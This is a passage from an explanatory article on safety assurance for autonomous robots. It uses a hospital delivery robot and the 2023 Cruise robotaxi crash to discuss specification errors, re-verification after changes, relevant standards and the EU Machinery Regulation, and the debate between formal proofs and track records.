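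A monitor also needs an instruction for how the robot should respond to a detected problem. Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect weakened brakes but doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop work or drive only in easier conditions. The hospital could decide in advance to limit the robot to 0.75 m/s when the floor is wet. At that speed, the usual distance of 1.70 m from a person is enough even if the robot brakes at only 0.7 m/s². But the trip then takes 81 s, which leaves 9 s for waiting instead of the 20 s in assumption B, so the hospital would also have to relax the deadline.

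On this evidence, the manager shouldn't accept the robot for unrestricted use. The manager could reasonably accept it for quiet hours, with the lower speed and a longer deadline on wet floors, once somebody has settled what it should do when people trap it in a doorway. The car industry calls such a list of operating conditions an operational design domain.

### A robotaxi that moved off after a collision

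On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

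The car's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. The impact was frontal and called for an emergency stop, but the software classified it as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over into the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't accept this as a place to stop, so the car kept moving and dragged the pedestrian. It stopped only because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

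Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Given a side impact and that map, the car followed its written rule. Checking decisions only against the robot's beliefs, as Fisher and colleagues propose, could have passed the pullover as correct.

Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 s before the impact would have prevented it. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 s before she landed, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. A car that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had time to stop, so Exponent's figures support Koopman.

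Koopman also notes that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect that person. An assertion based on that law could have flagged the behaviour on earlier trips, without anyone getting hurt.

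Regulators then had to judge the car on incomplete information. According to the investigation, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise meant to let a video "speak for itself", but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Anyone approving a robot should therefore ask for a written list of known failures as well as the recordings.

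### Four kinds of error and how to recognise them

Harm or complaints after runs that passed every check are a sign that the specification is missing a clause. Hospital staff might complain, for instance, that the robot had waited outside a door all afternoon. In Cruise's case, no rule required the car, after hitting a person, to find out where they were before it moved. Koopman proposes such a rule, which would include checking under the car. Such gaps are easy to dismiss beforehand. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through this kind of crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and argues that such judgements should not override methodical safety analysis.

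A clause can require the wrong behaviour even when the robot's information is correct. Signs of this are that people object to behaviour the clause requires, or that a monitor reports violations nobody minds. Cruise's collision software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so the car could have pulled over after a real side impact with a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian might also have been under a wheel. Koopman would have the car wait briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds but found it already pulling over. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, traffic flow took priority over a person's safety.

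The collision software assumed that the pedestrian's last tracked position was still correct, and the stopping rule assumed that the map was correct. Both assumptions were false. The hospital's formulas can't reveal such an error, because they all pass when a visitor walks at 1.4 m/s, whatever the robot does. A measurement outside the stated range, such as this speed, shows that an assumption is false.

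**A model that doesn't match the robot.** In a simulator whose laser scanners detected everything around the bumper, the software could have correctly located the pedestrian in front of the car and kept the car still. A mismatch shows up when the model and the robot behave differently in the same situation, as when the hospital robot takes 0.71 m to stop instead of the predicted 0.5 m. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between models of a robot's surroundings and the real world. Even a crude model can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test, although reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one.

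Each kind of error needs a different repair. If a clause is missing or wrong, someone has to rewrite the specification, because further tests against the old one will keep passing. If an assumption is false, the hospital can choose a more cautious limit or restrict where the robot works. If the model is wrong, the engineer has to correct it and repeat the calculations that used it.

### What to check again after a change

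An assurance case applies to one version of the robot in one place. If either changes, some of the evidence no longer applies, and the links between claims and evidence show which evidence is affected.

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New route-choosing software behind the same monitor | Arrival times, idling, doorway and porter-call results | The proof of the braking rule, monitor and fallback |
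| New map | Checks of wards, routes and doorways | The braking proof and the brake tests |
| New sensor | Detection rates, blind spots and reaction time | The braking formula, with the new reaction time |
| New site | Walking speeds, floor grip, crowding and counts of clean trips | Proofs and model searches whose assumptions match the new site |

Changing a single number can affect several clauses. If the engineer lowers the braking figure to 0.7 m/s² to allow for wet floors, the robot needs 2.39 m of room at full speed, but something counts as "in its way" only within 2 m. The robot will therefore slow down for people who aren't yet "in its way", and assumption B doesn't count those delays, so someone has to recheck the deadline.

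Cruise's response to its crash shows how hard it is to check a repair for a rare fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of driverless software, released over two years. The company spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. It then wrote an update and installed it first on its supervised test fleet.

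Cruise stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October, but that covers only one sequence of events. Confirming by driving that such collisions now happen less than once in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without one. A practical check would instead simulate many variations, with people of different sizes, in different positions and under different parts of the car, and would include runs with errors in the map.

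Leahy and colleagues discuss a more ambitious approach, in which the robot monitors its own assurance case. It would detect when a change had weakened the case, warn its users and perhaps run new simulations. Engineers would also have to verify the rechecking software.

### What standards and the law require

The EU's machinery law and the main standards for mobile robots set safety requirements, but none of them requires a robot to deliver anything on time. A hospital therefore has to put its task clauses in the purchase contract.

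ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is the closest match for a delivery robot. It covers personal and commercial robots, including their physical contact with people, but isn't intended for industrial or medical applications. A robot that only carries medicine may not count as medical, but the hospital should get the manufacturer's answer in writing. In mid-2026 the second edition, which will replace the 2014 edition, was a final draft awaiting approval.

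ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO also has a working draft for other mobile robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. In September, a new US standard on the duties of companies that use industrial mobile robots completed a series on the robots' safety, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 3691-4 doesn't cover robots that have to balance actively, such as those that walk on two legs. These robots may fall over if they lose power, so cutting the power isn't a safe fallback and they need different rules. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year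 timeline from July 2025, which points to publication in 2028. The standard will apply only in industrial workplaces, so it won't cover a walking robot in a hospital corridor.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It was developed mainly for self-driving vehicles and requires a safety case instead of prescribing particular tests or pass marks. It too covers safety, not how well a product does its job.

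The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market before that date must meet the 2006 directive, with no transition period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets essential health and safety requirements before they attach the CE mark, as EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains.

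One aim of the Regulation is to address risks from autonomous mobile machinery and AI, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery the novelties of EU regulation* lists a new requirement on supervisory functions and amended requirements for autonomous mobile machines. Maintworld's *Machinery Regulation 2027* says that software updates must remain traceable for five years, and that six types of machine, including some with AI, need certification by an outside body.

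Standards that address performance can do so separately from safety. EN IEC 62849, published in January, sets out how to evaluate the performance of household robots that work on indoor floors, other than cleaning robots, according to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026). If one laboratory tests a robot's safety and another its performance, a buyer should also ask how often the robot completes its task safely.

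### Proofs or track records

Engineers disagree about how much formal evidence a robot needs before anyone certifies it. Luckcuck argues that developers of systems that could hurt people should use the most robust methods available, including formal methods alongside other techniques. A stricter view is that regulators should refuse to certify a safety-critical robot without formal evidence. The best argument for this view is Butler and Finelli's calculation that testing can't confirm very low failure rates in any practical amount of time.

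Others trust statistics and operating experience more, because an operating record includes the effects of sensor mistakes, clauses missing from the specification and people nobody thought to model. Waymo's injury record is the strongest example. Proving that Cruise's software followed its pullover rule would not have protected the pedestrian.

A clean track record can also be weak evidence that a robot has no dangerous fault. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and cited the company's overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running. The crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But if the fault causes a collision once every 10 to 100 million miles, as Cruise estimated, five million miles of driving had only a 5% to 39% chance of revealing it.

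The disagreement is partly about where the dangerous mistakes are likely to be. A proof is most valuable for a short rule with well-understood physics, such as when to brake, because it covers combinations of conditions too rare to appear in tests. It is much less useful for recognising people in camera images, where the requirement itself is hard to write. Luckcuck recommends dividing the robot's software in a similar way, using inspectable, rule-based software for high-level decisions and learned software for tasks such as vision. The robot's architecture should keep mistakes in the learned parts from affecting its overall behaviour.

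Whichever evidence the manager uses, they should choose the standard of comparison before seeing the results. Koopman criticises Exponent for judging the Cruise car sometimes as a highly capable robot and sometimes against a reasonable human driver. The hospital could compare its robot with the porters who carry the medicine now, on both injuries and late deliveries.

For the hospital robot, the manager should require a proof of the braking rule, measured detection rates for the sensors and staged trials of the porter calls. A porter should also walk with the robot at first, ready to stop it. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. At 100 trips a day, the robot would make about 3,000 accompanied trips in a month. If it breaks no safety clause on any of them, the hospital can put the failure rate below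 about 1 in 1,000 for that version of the robot in that corridor.
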